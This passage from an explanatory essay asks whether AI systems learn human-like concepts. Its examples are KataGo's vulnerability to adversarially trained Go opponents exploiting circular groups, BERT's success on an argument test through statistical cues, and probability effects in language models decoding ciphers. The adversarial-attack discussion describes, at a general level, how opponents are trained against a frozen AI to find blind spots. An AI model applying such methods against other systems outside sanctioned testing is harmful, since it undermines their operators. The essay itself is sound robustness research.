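The transformer's failure weakens part of Wu's explanation, because attention connects distant points directly and a transformer does not have to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour. The rarity of rings in the training games could still explain why both designs fail. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because playing only copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that neither side handles well.

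A network's design may still matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers and was trained on a million games between strong human players. On 24 recorded games by Wang and colleagues' adversary, the paper reports an "attack probability" of 23.9%, compared with 70.4% for a convolutional network trained on the same human games. But recorded games are a fixed attack, and Tseng and colleagues' defended programs also did well until someone trained a new adversary against them. Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the problems that Go programs still struggle with.

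### What Go rules out

Ilyas and colleagues' account of real but invisible features does not explain this weakness. People can see the ring, and a program gains nothing by misjudging it, since it loses the stones. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go, unlike the example with 10,000 weak coordinates, has no basic conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy. KataGo probably uses patterns that people have not noticed, which would help explain its strength, but here it fails on one that beginners can learn.

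The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because nobody can make a fixed copy of a Go champion, query it millions of times and train an opponent on the answers. A reader commenting on the post imagines doing this to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and doubts that the result would count as a person beating him. People may well have weaknesses that only such a search would find. But novices avoid this one after a short explanation, and KataGo still had it when given an hour per move. Superhuman average performance therefore does not guarantee that a system has reliably learned even the basic concepts of its task.

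### Cues in an argument test

Early language models offer a closer parallel to the cow on grass. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a test in which a system reads a reason and a claim and chooses which of two assumptions connects them. Here is an invented example:

- Reason: the shop closes at six.
- Claim: we can buy milk after work.
- Assumptions: work ends before six, or work does not end before six.

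The test's creators tried several simple models, which did poorly, and concluded that nobody could solve the task just by looking at which words it contains. Two years later, Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that BERT, an early language model, got up to 77% of the answers right, only three points below the average for untrained people. They showed that statistical cues in the data set accounted for all of this success. On a version of the test without those cues, every model they tried did no better than guessing.

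The task's structure makes it possible to cancel such cues. If the claim in the example changes to "we cannot buy milk after work", the second assumption becomes the right one. When the test includes both versions, a rule that always avoids the word "not" is right exactly half the time, while someone who follows the argument gets both right. The first models' failure had shown only that those models could not exploit the words, a much weaker conclusion than the test's creators drew. BERT's drop in score is equally weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026.

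### Probable and improbable answers

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word. McCoy and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that this training would affect even tasks in which probability should not matter. In a shift cipher, for example, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". Decoding takes the same steps whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an odd one, but the models did better when the correct answer was probable text.

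A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model's imperfect decoding favours the correct sentence over a similar one by 20 to 1, but the other sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text. A system that combines both kinds of evidence gets

$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}=20\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{5},$$

so it prefers the wrong sentence by 5 to 1. Relying on what people usually write is sensible when the decoding is uncertain. With perfect decoding, the frequency of the sentences would make no difference. The effect can therefore show up in accuracy only while a model still makes mistakes.

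OpenAI's o1 was an early test of whether training a model to reason would change this. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) compared it with five other models on shift ciphers and three other ways of rearranging text. All six were more accurate when the answer was probable. o1 also produced more tokens, or pieces of text, while working towards an answer when the answer was improbable or the version of the task was rare.

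The second measure can reveal a difference that accuracy does not. A newer model might decode every message correctly and still need much more work for the unusual ones, as KataGo needs more search to survive some attacks. Even that would not show that its features are unlike a person's, since people also read familiar phrases more easily than strange ones. To make the comparison, researchers would need to have people decode the same messages and record how long they take as well as how often they are right.

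### Which human features?

The features people use are harder to identify when a task involves the meaning of words. In vision, a researcher can change an animal's outline and see whether people's answers change. In Go, players can say they are counting liberties, which the rules define. A concept such as "dog" has no comparable definition, and people take different things from a description depending on what they want to do with it.

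*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how language models and people balance brevity against meaning. A person who hears about a large brown Labrador barking loudly near a playground may remember only a big, scary dog near children. Remembering "dog" instead of the breed saves $\log_2 16=4$ bits if there are 16 equally common breeds. The shorter version still includes the danger, which matters to a parent, but a vet might need to know the breed.

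The study measures this balance in the geometry of a model's internal representations of words. It describes its measures as a proxy that does not capture every aspect of human abstraction. One proxy may not be enough, because the parent and the vet keep different features of the same dog. A model could match one of them and differ from the other, so a claim that it uses human features has to specify the task as well as the concept.
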